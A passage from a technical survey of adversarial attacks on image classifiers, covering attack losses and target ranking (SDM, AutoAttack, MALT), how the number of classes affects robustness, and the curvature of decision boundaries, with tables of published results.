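| Mustafa et al. | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Jin and Rinard | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Ding et al. | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
| Pang et al. | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |
| Carmon et al. | 61.73% | 60.61% | 60.88% | 60.08% |

Jitter was the strongest loss on all 19 networks, often by less than one point, though it had the advantage of a noise level tuned separately for each network. Among the other three losses, the logit-gap loss was strongest on 12 networks, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three. On most networks, these three differed by a few points at most.

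The Jin and Rinard network has logits close to zero, so cross-entropy gives all the wrong classes nearly equal weight. Rescaling the logits reduced its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack from 52.34% to 18.29%, which fits the weighted-average account. But the logit-gap loss doesn't average at all and still left accuracy at 47.78%, so averaging can't be the only obstacle. Adding the noise reduced accuracy further, from 18.13% to 7.54%, which is fairly direct evidence that the attack had been missing reachable classes or routes to them.

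*Sequential Difference Maximization* proposes an attack, SDM, that works in stages. The first stage lowers the true class's probability. Later stages raise the leading wrong class's probability while lowering the second-largest probability, then the third-largest, and so on. The tests used one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, with several kinds of adversarial training, including TRADES and MART. The table gives error rates at 8/255 after 1,000 steps.

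| Data | Training | PGD | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with DLR | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 49.15% | 49.61% | 52.86% | 53.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 45.91% | 46.81% | 50.36% | 52.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 72.06% | 72.46% | 76.10% | 77.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 67.47% | 68.06% | 72.09% | 73.48% |

On these four networks, switching from cross-entropy to DLR raised error rates more than switching from DLR to SDM. Averaged over all the tests, including those with ℓ2 budgets, SDM's error rates were 2.8 points above those of APGD with cross-entropy and 1.6 above those of APGD with DLR. Replacing APGD with SDM in AutoAttack raised its error rate by an average of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training on images generated with SDM lowered error rates by about 2 points on both clean and attacked images.

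SDM's results support moving beyond cross-entropy. But SDM changes the losses, their order and the restart scheme all at once, so the results don't show which change caused the improvement.

### Why one target can fail where another succeeds

The class that an untargeted attack moves toward is determined during optimization and may not be the easiest to reach. Running a targeted attack once for each incorrect class tries them all. Carlini and Wagner call the easiest of these targets the best case, the hardest the worst case and a random one the average case. They consider untargeted attacks strictly less powerful than targeted ones and leave them out of their paper.

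AutoAttack runs one untargeted APGD attack with cross-entropy loss and a targeted APGD attack, using a version of the DLR loss, on each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. It also runs FAB, a minimum-norm attack related to DeepFool, on nine target classes, and Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients.

The targeted loss needs a different denominator. If the target t is the third-ranked class, f_y − f_t equals f_(1) − f_(3) for a correctly classified image, so with the original denominator the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore replace f_(3) in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth largest logits.

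Even the right target doesn't guarantee success, because the best direction may barely reduce the logit gap at first. Schwinn and colleagues measured this gap for Ding and colleagues' network along the straight line from each clean image to its perturbed version. With cross-entropy, the average gap shrank from the start and reached zero 42% of the way along. With Jitter, it barely changed at first and reached zero only after 63%, yet Jitter caused misclassifications on more images.

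A related problem, known as imbalanced gradients, can arise with a single competitor. The gradient difference has two parts, one that raises the competitor's logit and one that lowers the true class's. If one part is much larger at the starting point, it determines the direction even if it soon stops having much effect.

Suppose an image has one pixel x, which starts at 0 and can take negative values. The true class's logit is 1 + 4x between −0.05 and 0.05 and constant beyond that range, and the competitor's logit is 2x. The attack tries to increase the competitor's logit minus the true class's logit. This difference has slope 2 − 4 = −2 at the start, so the attack lowers x. Below −0.05 the true logit is constant, so the competitor's slope pushes x back up. With small steps, x stays near −0.05, although raising it past 0.6 would have changed the label. An attack that first follows only the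 competitor's logit, then switches to the difference after x passes 0.05, avoids this problem. A random start above 0.05 also avoids it.

An attack can also try several target classes and keep the attempt with the smallest remaining logit gap, or margin. The locally linear attack does this after one step per class, and minimum-margin attacks do the same with longer runs. The margin measures progress better than cross-entropy because its sign shows whether the attack succeeded, but a small margin after a failed attempt doesn't prove that the boundary is close.

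### Ranking targets by estimated distance

AutoAttack ranks its targets by logit, which leaves out the length of the gradient difference. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) rank them by estimated distance instead. MALT takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and estimates the distance to each as g_k/‖u_k‖, computed at the unperturbed image. It then runs targeted APGD with the DLR loss on the nine classes with the smallest estimates, stopping at the first success.

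MALT uses the same ratio as DeepFool but computes it only once, while DeepFool recomputes it after every step. Computing it once works only if the gradients don't change enough during the attack to make the ranking of classes misleading. Melamed and colleagues derive the ratio for ℓ2 perturbations but test it with ℓ∞ budgets, for which the denominator should use the ℓ1 norm. The choice of norm can change which class ranks first, as the earlier four-pixel example showed.

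They tested nine networks trained to resist attacks: four on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255 and five on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The table shows accuracy under each attack. The count of extra images is based on test sets of 10,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

| Data | Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images fooled | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 (Wang et al.) | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.4× |
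| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 (Wang et al.) | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 (Cui et al.) | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.4× |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 (Gowal et al.) | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.4× |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2× |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2× |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.9× |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.0× |
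| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0× |

According to the paper, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack fooled, plus a very small number of others. The CIFAR-100 comparison also favours MALT, because it uses MALT's best result from five runs and AutoAttack's result from a public leaderboard.

The speed-up matters more in practice, but little of it comes from the ranking. If every attack runs to the end, AutoAttack takes 9,727 forward and backward passes per image. Square Attack accounts for 5,000 of them, FAB for 2,727 and targeted APGD for 1,800. MALT keeps the targeted APGD runs, adds 100 passes for the ranking and drops everything else. The ranking lets MALT drop the other attacks without losing any successes.

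A fairer test of the ranking holds the attack fixed and changes only the order of the targets, as the paper does for Swin-L. With MALT's order, more of the successful attacks used the first target, and the nine targets together fooled more images than the nine with the highest logits. In two ImageNet examples where AutoAttack failed, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 left Swin-L's accuracy unchanged at 59.84%. The ranking also needs a strong attack, since using it with FAB left the accuracy at 60.64%, higher than with AutoAttack. No independent test of MALT appears to have been published.

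### Are the top few classes enough?

Nine targets chosen by logit seem to be nearly enough to measure a full attack's success rate on an adversarially trained network. MALT's better ranking never lowered accuracy by more than 0.07 points compared with AutoAttack. But AutoAttack also includes an untargeted attack and Square Attack, which can end in any class and may make up for a bad choice of targets.

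The logit ranking matters more for a single image or when compute is limited. An attacker who can try only one or two targets gains from trying the nearest class first, as MALT's chart suggests. A study that reports the smallest perturbation for each image can be badly wrong about an image whose nearest class ranks 52nd, even if such images are too rare to affect the success rate.

With ten classes, a targeted attack can try all nine wrong classes, so their ranking affects only the running time. An untargeted attack can still move toward a poorly chosen class, which is why the choice of loss made such a difference on some CIFAR-10 networks.

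The Places365 and ImageNet counts of where attacks end used ordinary networks, while the tests of MALT, SDM and Jitter used networks trained to resist attacks. On an ordinary network, a strong attack with the usual budgets fools nearly every image whichever target it tries first, so success rates would hardly differ between rankings of the targets. Comparing rankings on ordinary networks would have to involve measuring how large a perturbation each target needs.

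## Does having more classes make a classifier easier to fool?

In most experiments on image classifiers, networks trained on more classes were easier to fool. It is less clear whether the number of classes was the cause, because other properties of the task changed with it.

The question also combines three separate claims. Adding classes may bring a boundary closer to the input, which would help any good attack. It may make a particular attack less efficient, as when FGSM averages over more gradient differences, which would make the classifier look harder to fool than it is. Two-class tasks may also be easier to learn, so training puts the boundary in a better place.

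### Merging the labels of a trained network

Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes, and we merge its labels into two groups, animals and vehicles. The network stays the same, but "cat" and "dog" now both count as "animal". No input is closer to a change of label than before.

This holds because any perturbation that moves an input from one group to the other must also change its ten-class label, since no class belongs to both groups. Every perturbation that fools the merged classifier therefore fools the ten-class classifier too, so the smallest one for the merged classifier can't be smaller than the smallest for the ten-class classifier. The argument holds for any norm and any network. Burfitt and colleagues describe a multi-class decision boundary as the union of the pieces between pairs of decision regions. Merging removes the pieces between classes in the same group and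 leaves the others in place.

In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, the point (0, 0) was 1 unit from C and 2 units from B. Merging A with C removes the nearer border, which increases the distance to the nearest border to 2. Merging B with C leaves that distance at 1.

The proof requires merging the final labels, not the probabilities. If a network gives "truck" a probability of 0.4 and "cat" and "dog" 0.3 each, it predicts "truck", but the two animal classes total 0.6, so adding probabilities can move the boundary.

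Merging classes can also make a particular attack more effective. In the earlier three-class example, FGSM needed ε = 0.5, while a step aimed at A needed only 0.125. If we merge B with the correct class, the loss becomes −ln(p_y + p_B), and its gradient has the same signs as the step aimed at A. FGSM then succeeds at 0.125, so the classifier looks less robust to FGSM with fewer classes, even though the minimal perturbation is the same.

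None of this shows how easily a binary network trained from scratch can be fooled, since it has different weights and a different boundary. Tanay and Griffin showed that two classifiers can agree on all the data even when one has its boundary ten times closer to the data. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) describes two opposing intuitions: a binary network has an easier task, but a network trained on finer labels gets more information about each image.

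### The smallest of K−1 distances

For a linear classifier, the distance to a change of label is the smallest of K−1 distances, one for each competitor. Suppose these distances are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The smallest exceeds t only if all of them do, which has probability (1 − t)^(K−1). Integrating this probability gives the mean of the smallest distance:

∫₀¹ (1 − t)^(K−1) dt = 1/K

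The mean is 0.5 with two classes and 0.1 with ten. In a real classifier the decline should be slower, because the distances are correlated. Every logit gap contains the correct class's logit, and every gradient difference contains −∇f_y. If a photograph is blurred and the correct class's logit is low, all the boundaries tend to be close. The logits of similar incorrect classes also tend to rise together, since a change that makes a cat look more like a dog may also make it look more like a wolf.

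If all K−1 distances were equal, adding classes would make no difference. In an intermediate case, each distance is the average of two random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one shared by all the classes and one specific to that class. The mean of the smallest distance is then 1/4 + 1/(2K), which stays above 0.25 however many classes there are.

The 1/K result also assumes that distances near zero are as common as any others. If the distances were independent but spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, going from two classes to ten would reduce the mean smallest distance only from 0.75 to 0.55.

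Competing classes also differ in how often they are near an image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close to a CIFAR-10 image and recorded the class on the other side. The first 50 directions usually led to more classes in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. The classes were also more evenly represented, except around images of birds and ships. In an ordinary network, some classes therefore account for more of the nearby boundary than others, and adding a class that is rarely nearby would have little effect on how easily the network is fooled.

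Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive a limit that doesn't require independent distances. They assume that a generator produces each image from a list of normally distributed random numbers, and they bound how far this list can move before the label changes. If the K classes are equally common, their theorem implies that for at least half of all images this distance is no more than

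Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K)) − Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The three columns below use different scales, so only the rate at which each falls is comparable.

| Number of classes | Mean smallest distance, independent | Mean smallest distance, half shared | Upper bound on the median from Fawzi et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
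| 100 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Going from two classes to 1,000 lowers the bound by a factor of 3.4, compared with 500 for independent distances. But the bound only limits how robust the best possible classifier can be. A real network may be far less robust than the bound allows, in which case lowering the bound has no direct effect on it. Fawzi and colleagues also note that an earlier theoretical bound showed the opposite trend, with the probability of fooling the classifier falling as the number of classes grew.

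### Networks trained on pairs of classes

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. All the networks had the same convolutional design and a single output. The attack computed the loss gradient once for each correctly classified image, then tried 256 step lengths along the gradient, up to an ℓ2 size of 5. The table shows five of the pairs, with the mean size taken over the images for which the attack succeeded.

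| Pair | Test accuracy | Correctly classified test images fooled | Mean ℓ2 size of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 82.60% | 99.82% | 0.35 |
| Bird and deer | 87.25% | 99.66% | 0.47 |
| Automobile and truck | 93.65% | 88.04% | 0.74 |
| Frog and ship | 97.10% | 69.82% | 1.42 |
| Automobile and horse | 98.80% | 97.17% | 1.47 |

Having only two classes doesn't make a network hard to fool. The paper's text gives an average test success rate of 79.48%, but the 45 figures in its table average about 90%. Two-class networks also vary greatly in how hard they are to fool. Fooling the automobile-and-horse network took perturbations four times as large, on average, as fooling the cat-and-dog network.

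The dataset also matters. Across a sample of class pairs from each dataset, the median success rate was 90% for CIFAR-10 and 53% for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For two pretrained ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes, the success rates were 94% and 97%. The ImageNet figures are weak evidence about the effect of the number of classes, because the images, networks and accuracy also differed.

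### Networks trained on two to ten classes

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) found in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* that robustness declined, with some random variation, as the number of classes grew on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They started with a few classes and trained a new network each time they added more, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the other two datasets. They tested each network with FGSM, FGSM after a random step, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, counting only images that the network had classified correctly.

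Each added class also brought more training images. In the same paper, Sun and colleagues varied the amount of training data without adding classes and found that robustness first fell and then rose as the data grew. So the larger training sets could explain some of the decline they attribute to the number of classes.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation on MNIST in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained nine networks, the first on the digits 0 and 1 and each later one with one more digit, and attacked them with FGSM. They then repeated the experiment with the training set fixed at 10,000 images, divided equally among the digits. Robustness declined as the number of classes grew in both versions, so a growing training set can't be the whole explanation. FGSM's averaging can't be either, because it should make the attack weaker when there are more classes.

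However, keeping the total number of images fixed reduces the number per digit from 5,000 with two digits to 1,000 with ten. The order in which digits are added also matters, because 0 and 1 look very different, while later additions create similar pairs such as 4 and 9. Adding the digits in many random orders would help separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their similarity.

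Qian and colleagues come closest to a controlled test. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images and changed only the labels. One class always kept its own label, and they merged the other nine to different degrees, giving between two and ten labels in total. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes. They trained all the networks adversarially, using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

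Every network faced the same two-way test, such as "dog" or "not dog". An attack that changed the prediction from cat to aeroplane didn't count, even if the network had separate labels for the two. This scoring removes the direct advantage of having fewer boundaries, so any remaining difference comes from how the labels affected training. Going from ten labels to six made little difference, but networks with four or two labels were clearly more robust.

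When Qian and colleagues trained the networks without attacks, using more labels slightly improved ordinary accuracy on the same two-way decision. The binary task therefore had an advantage only under attack.

This is good evidence that coarser labels can help adversarial training, but the number of classes may not be the only explanation. The binary network trains against only the errors that count in the test, while the ten-class network also has to resist errors that don't count, such as confusing cats with aeroplanes. The two groups also differ in size. A network that always answered "not dog" would be right on 90% of CIFAR-10's test images, and no perturbation could change its answer. A bias towards "not dog" could therefore raise the binary network's robustness score, unless the scoring gives both groups equal weight.

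More recent results are mixed. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) compares image classifiers with 2, 14 and 25 classes and finds that those with fewer classes are more robust. The attack uses universal perturbations computed on other networks, so the results depend partly on how well the perturbations transfer. The paper also reports that perturbations transfer better when the networks used to create them have more classes.

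*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) reports a result in the opposite direction for networks that detect malicious internet traffic using lookup tables instead of weights. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, adversarial attacks got 31% of malicious traffic past one binary network and 43% past another. When the same two designs had to name the type of malicious traffic, they mistook at most 18% and 25% of any type for normal traffic, respectively. On the CICIDS dataset, the binary and multi-class rates were similar. These networks are very different from image classifiers, but the UNSW-NB15 result shows that the binary version of a task is not always more robust.

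None of these studies holds the training data, architecture and clean accuracy fixed at the same time, and a short search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that does.

### Accuracy, similar classes and output design

Accuracy is hard to hold fixed because adding classes usually makes a task harder. If a study counts every test image, the images that a network already misclassifies make it look less robust. Counting only correctly classified images avoids this, but then each network is tested on a different set of images, and a less accurate network's set excludes more of the difficult ones. Li and colleagues chose MNIST partly because a network can be about as accurate on all ten digits as on a few of them.

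The similarity of the classes can affect robustness even when their number stays the same. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on three datasets with 11 classes each. The classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures in the first dataset, ImageNet categories in the second, and random images with a different range of pixel values for each class in the third. Under FGSM, the style classifier was the least robust and the pixel-range classifier was the most robust. Making the pixel ranges overlap reduced robustness.

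*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows theoretically that even an accurate linear or quadratic classifier can't be robust if the classes are hard to distinguish. Splitting "dog" into breeds adds classes and makes the closest ones more similar, so an experiment that does this can't separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their similarity.

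Studies may also change the output layer along with the number of classes. A softmax over two logits gives the same probabilities as a single output passed through a sigmoid, the function σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), if that output equals the logit gap. With one sigmoid per class, the probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. The usual loss for this design, binary cross-entropy, has the gradient

∇J = −(1 − σ(f_y)) ∇f_y + Σ σ(f_k) ∇f_k, where k runs over the wrong classes

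When each class has its own sigmoid, the weight on lowering the correct logit can differ from the total weight on raising the wrong ones, whereas softmax makes them equal. If the correct logit is 6 and the wrong logits are −4 and −5, the attack puts a weight of 0.0025 on lowering the correct logit and a total of 0.025, ten times as much, on raising the wrong ones. The attack therefore no longer follows an average of gradient differences.

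Li and colleagues compared a softmax network with a sigmoid network on all ten MNIST digits. The softmax network's accuracy fell faster at FGSM budgets below about 0.1, but the sigmoid network's accuracy was lower at larger budgets. Either design could therefore look more robust in a study that used only one budget.

Qian and colleagues also built a ten-class classifier from ten binary networks, each trained to recognise one class, and chose the class whose network gave the highest score. They compared it with a single ten-class ResNet-18, training both adversarially. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy after 20 steps of PGD was 44.4% for the combined classifier and 43.2% for the single network. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the figures were 63.8% and 51.1%.

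Both classifiers have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain the difference. The combined classifier has about ten times as many parameters and was more accurate without an attack (80.5% compared with 76.6%). Its large advantage under Carlini and Wagner's attack may be partly because that attack was weaker than PGD, which reduced the combined classifier's accuracy much further at the same budget.

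## How flat are real decision boundaries around an input?

FGSM and DeepFool both choose a direction from gradients at a single point, which works well only if the logits keep changing at about the same rate along that direction. FGSM needs this to hold over its whole perturbation budget, while DeepFool recomputes the gradients after each step and so can handle more curvature. How well either attack works on a neural network depends on how much the pairwise boundaries bend near real inputs.

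### What curvature does to distances

The curvature of a line at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a straight line has a curvature of 0. A pairwise boundary in a space of d pixels is a surface with d−1 dimensions, and it can bend differently in each of them. To measure how it bends in a direction v, we cut it with the plane that contains v and the perpendicular to the boundary, and take the curvature of the resulting line. If f is the logit gap, H is the table of its second derivatives and v has length 1, this curvature is

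κ(v) = −(v · Hv) / ‖∇f‖₂

κ is positive where the boundary curves around the input and negative where it curves away from it. The principal curvatures are the values of κ along a particular set of perpendicular directions, which includes the directions of largest and smallest curvature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures.

With two pixels, the boundary has only one principal curvature at each point. Suppose the gap is f = 4 − x₁² − x₂², so the boundary is a circle of radius 2. An input at (1, 0) is inside the circle, 1 away from the boundary, and the curvature is +1/2. The gap at this input is 3 and its gradient has length 2, so the first-order estimate of the distance is 1.5, which is too long. An input at (3, 0) is outside the circle and also 1 away from the boundary, but the curvature is now −1/2. The gap is −5 and its gradient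 has length 6, so the estimate is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is too short.

These errors arise because the slope of f changes on the way to the boundary. The function 2 − √(x₁² + x₂²) has the same circle as its boundary but a constant slope along this path, so its estimate is exactly 1. The boundary's own curvature matters when an attack approaches at an angle. The table shows how far an input has to move when the nearest boundary point is 1 away.

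| Boundary | Straight towards it | At 45 degrees | At 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves around the input (from (1, 0)) | 1 | 1.16 | 1.73 |
| Flat | 1 | 1.41 | Never crosses |
| Bends away (from (3, 0)) | 1 | Never crosses | Never crosses |

The sign step in FGSM is usually at an angle to the boundary's perpendicular, about 37 degrees if the gradient's entries are normally distributed. It therefore crosses the boundary sooner if the boundary curves around the input than if it is flat, and later if the boundary bends away. DeepFool's ℓ2 step starts out perpendicular to the linearised boundary, but if the real boundary is curved, its perpendicular at the crossing point may have a different direction. The angle measurements in SuperDeepFool detected this error.

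### Random noise and the square root of the dimension

Random noise is much weaker than an attack because its effects on the logit gap mostly cancel. If a flat boundary is at distance r, noise in a random direction typically needs a length of about √d · r to cross it. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this for linear classifiers with any number of classes. They also find that an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace needs one about √(d/m) times as long as the minimum. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the input, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as long as the minimum. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gives a linear example with 2,500 dimensions in which robustness to uniform random noise is at least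 15 times the robustness to adversarial perturbations.

A curved boundary complicates this because random noise moves the input so far. Over a sideways distance of √d r, a surface with curvature κ departs from its flat approximation by about κdr²/2, which is small compared with r only if κr is well below 2/d. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for nonlinear classifiers has a condition of this form. For a single random direction on a CIFAR-10 image, it requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary.

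That condition is stricter than it needs to be for most noise, because it is based on the boundary's sharpest bend, while the effect of a random direction depends mostly on the average curvature. The researchers report that their estimates were very accurate for the deep networks of the time. This suggests that the average curvature near images was small, but it does not rule out strong curvature in a few directions.

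### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for those directions in two small CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 1,000 images, they found an approximate nearest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and more of these were negative.

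The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. The researchers collected the most curved directions around 100 training images, extracted the shared ones, and found that the boundary was also strongly curved in those directions near images they had not used. They then built a subspace from the first 200 shared directions and measured what fraction of a perturbation's length lay in it.

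| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise matches the √(200/3,072) = 0.255 expected by chance. Squaring the adversarial values gives the share of squared length inside the subspace, which was about 40%, although the subspace has only 6.5% of the dimensions. LeNet was also much less robust to noise inside this subspace than to noise perpendicular to it.

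The same paper tested the linear picture on a larger scale. In a linear classifier, every decision region is convex, so any blend of two images with the same label keeps that label. For ImageNet networks, blends of two images kept the label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually lost it. The regions still appeared to be connected. In 3,000 attempts on an ImageNet network called CaffeNet, the researchers always found a path that joined two points with the same label without leaving the region.

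Shared curved directions help explain why universal perturbations work. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) compares a flat model of the boundary with a curved one. The flat model guarantees small universal perturbations only if the perpendiculars at different boundary points span few dimensions. In deep networks they typically span more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model can't fully explain why these networks are so vulnerable. If the boundary curves in the same direction around many images, a moderate step in that direction crosses it for all of them, as in the 90-degree column of the circle example.

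Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected these directions to individual classes. One direction for a CIFAR-10 network was a faint diamond-striped pattern, and adding or subtracting it made the network classify almost any image as a frog. Moving images along another direction stopped the network from recognising frogs. The "frog" logit changed in nearly the same way whatever the starting image, so the network was adding up evidence from separate patterns.

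Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components in selected directions. A small number of the most curved directions preserved much of the classification accuracy, while the flattest ones preserved little. When they confined DeepFool to a subspace, it found small perturbations only if the subspace contained directions useful for classification. They concluded that defences that suppress the vulnerable directions must also lose accuracy.

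They tested this on AlexNet by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet images from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 55.80%, and the share of images fooled by existing DeepFool perturbations fell from 100% to 32.75%. Making the perturbations five times longer raised that share to 94.35%, and their length was still only about 1% of the image's. Much of the apparent protection arose because DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where any disturbance can undo the attack.

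In the same study, directions taken from a collection of DeepFool perturbations preserved accuracy about as well as directions taken from second derivatives. The most curved directions therefore seem to be roughly the steep ones, which helps an attacker who computes only gradients.

### Curvature and adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They took ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and trained them further on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They compared the second derivatives of the loss at 100 test images before and after this extra training, and found that the curvature dropped sharply on both datasets.

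In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the logits are zero almost everywhere because the network is linear between kinks. The researchers therefore compared gradients at two points a fixed distance apart to measure how much the slope changes over a neighbourhood.

They also derived how the curvature of the loss limits the minimal ℓ2 perturbation r in a two-class problem. Let c be the increase in loss needed to change the label, g the gradient of the loss, ν the largest eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix (the strongest upward curvature in any direction), and u that direction. If the loss is quadratic near the input,

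(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and g·u = 0.5, the first-order estimate c/‖g‖ is 1 whatever the curvature. The bounds put the minimal perturbation between 0.73 and 1.00 for ν = 1 and between 0.36 and 0.40 for ν = 10. With everything else fixed, more upward curvature brings the boundary closer.

This need not contradict the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear function with a steep slope has a nearby boundary, and with the same slope, upward curvature can bring the boundary even closer.

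The loss can also curve where the boundary is flat, so part of the measured curvature comes from the loss function. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has a logit gap of 1 and the gap's gradient has length 1. The boundary is flat and exactly 1 away, but cross-entropy still curves because it passes the gap through an exponential and a logarithm. A first-order estimate of the distance based on the loss is 0.380/0.269, or about 1.41, while DeepFool's estimate, based on the logit gap, is exactly 1.

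In this linear example, the gradient points exactly along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average alignment between these directions was 0.43 before extra adversarial training and 0.90 after it. Perfect alignment is 1, and random directions typically give about 0.02. We would expect this increase if adversarial training had flattened the logits and left mainly the curvature that cross-entropy adds.

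Training with CURE, which penalizes changes in the gradient instead of using adversarial examples, tests whether lower curvature causes robustness. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, with the attacked rows measured after 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network and images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
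| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Penalising curvature gave most of the benefit of adversarial training, which is evidence that reducing curvature improves robustness. Other effects may account for the remaining difference of 4 to 7 points.

### Fifty directions around one image

Paiton and colleagues asked how many perpendicular directions lead to a nearby boundary, whereas the studies above mostly examined the boundary at its nearest point. They started with an approximately minimal ℓ2 perturbation, then repeatedly searched for the shortest perturbation perpendicular to all those already found. An optimiser minimised a combination of the perturbation's length and the inverse of the cross-entropy loss, while requiring a wrong label and valid pixel values. The length of each perturbation is therefore an upper bound on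 the distance to the boundary in the directions still available.

The experiment used a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70, each trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Every network correctly classified all 100 test images, ten from each class. The search found 50 directions for each image. The table shows accuracy under perturbations of a fixed length along the first and tenth directions.

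| ℓ2 length | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

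A perturbation of length 0.25 along the tenth direction still fooled the ordinary network on about nine images in ten. The distances to the boundary kept growing slowly in later directions. The perturbations became visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only after the 50th for the ordinary one.

In a linear classifier with ten classes, the search would find at most nine directions, because any direction at right angles to all nine gradient differences leaves every logit gap unchanged. The other 41 of the 50 directions exist only because the gradient differences change from place to place. Fifty directions are still less than 2% of the 3,072 available, so the result is compatible with a boundary that is flat in most directions.

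The boundary could still have been far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The distances increased smoothly as the subspace grew, although in some cross-sections the boundary was much further away between the axes. The distances varied less for the adversarially trained network. The researchers take this as evidence against adversarial examples being isolated points or coming from sharp protrusions of the boundary. The measurements exclude directions where the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range (up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one), so they underrepresent the far parts of the boundary.

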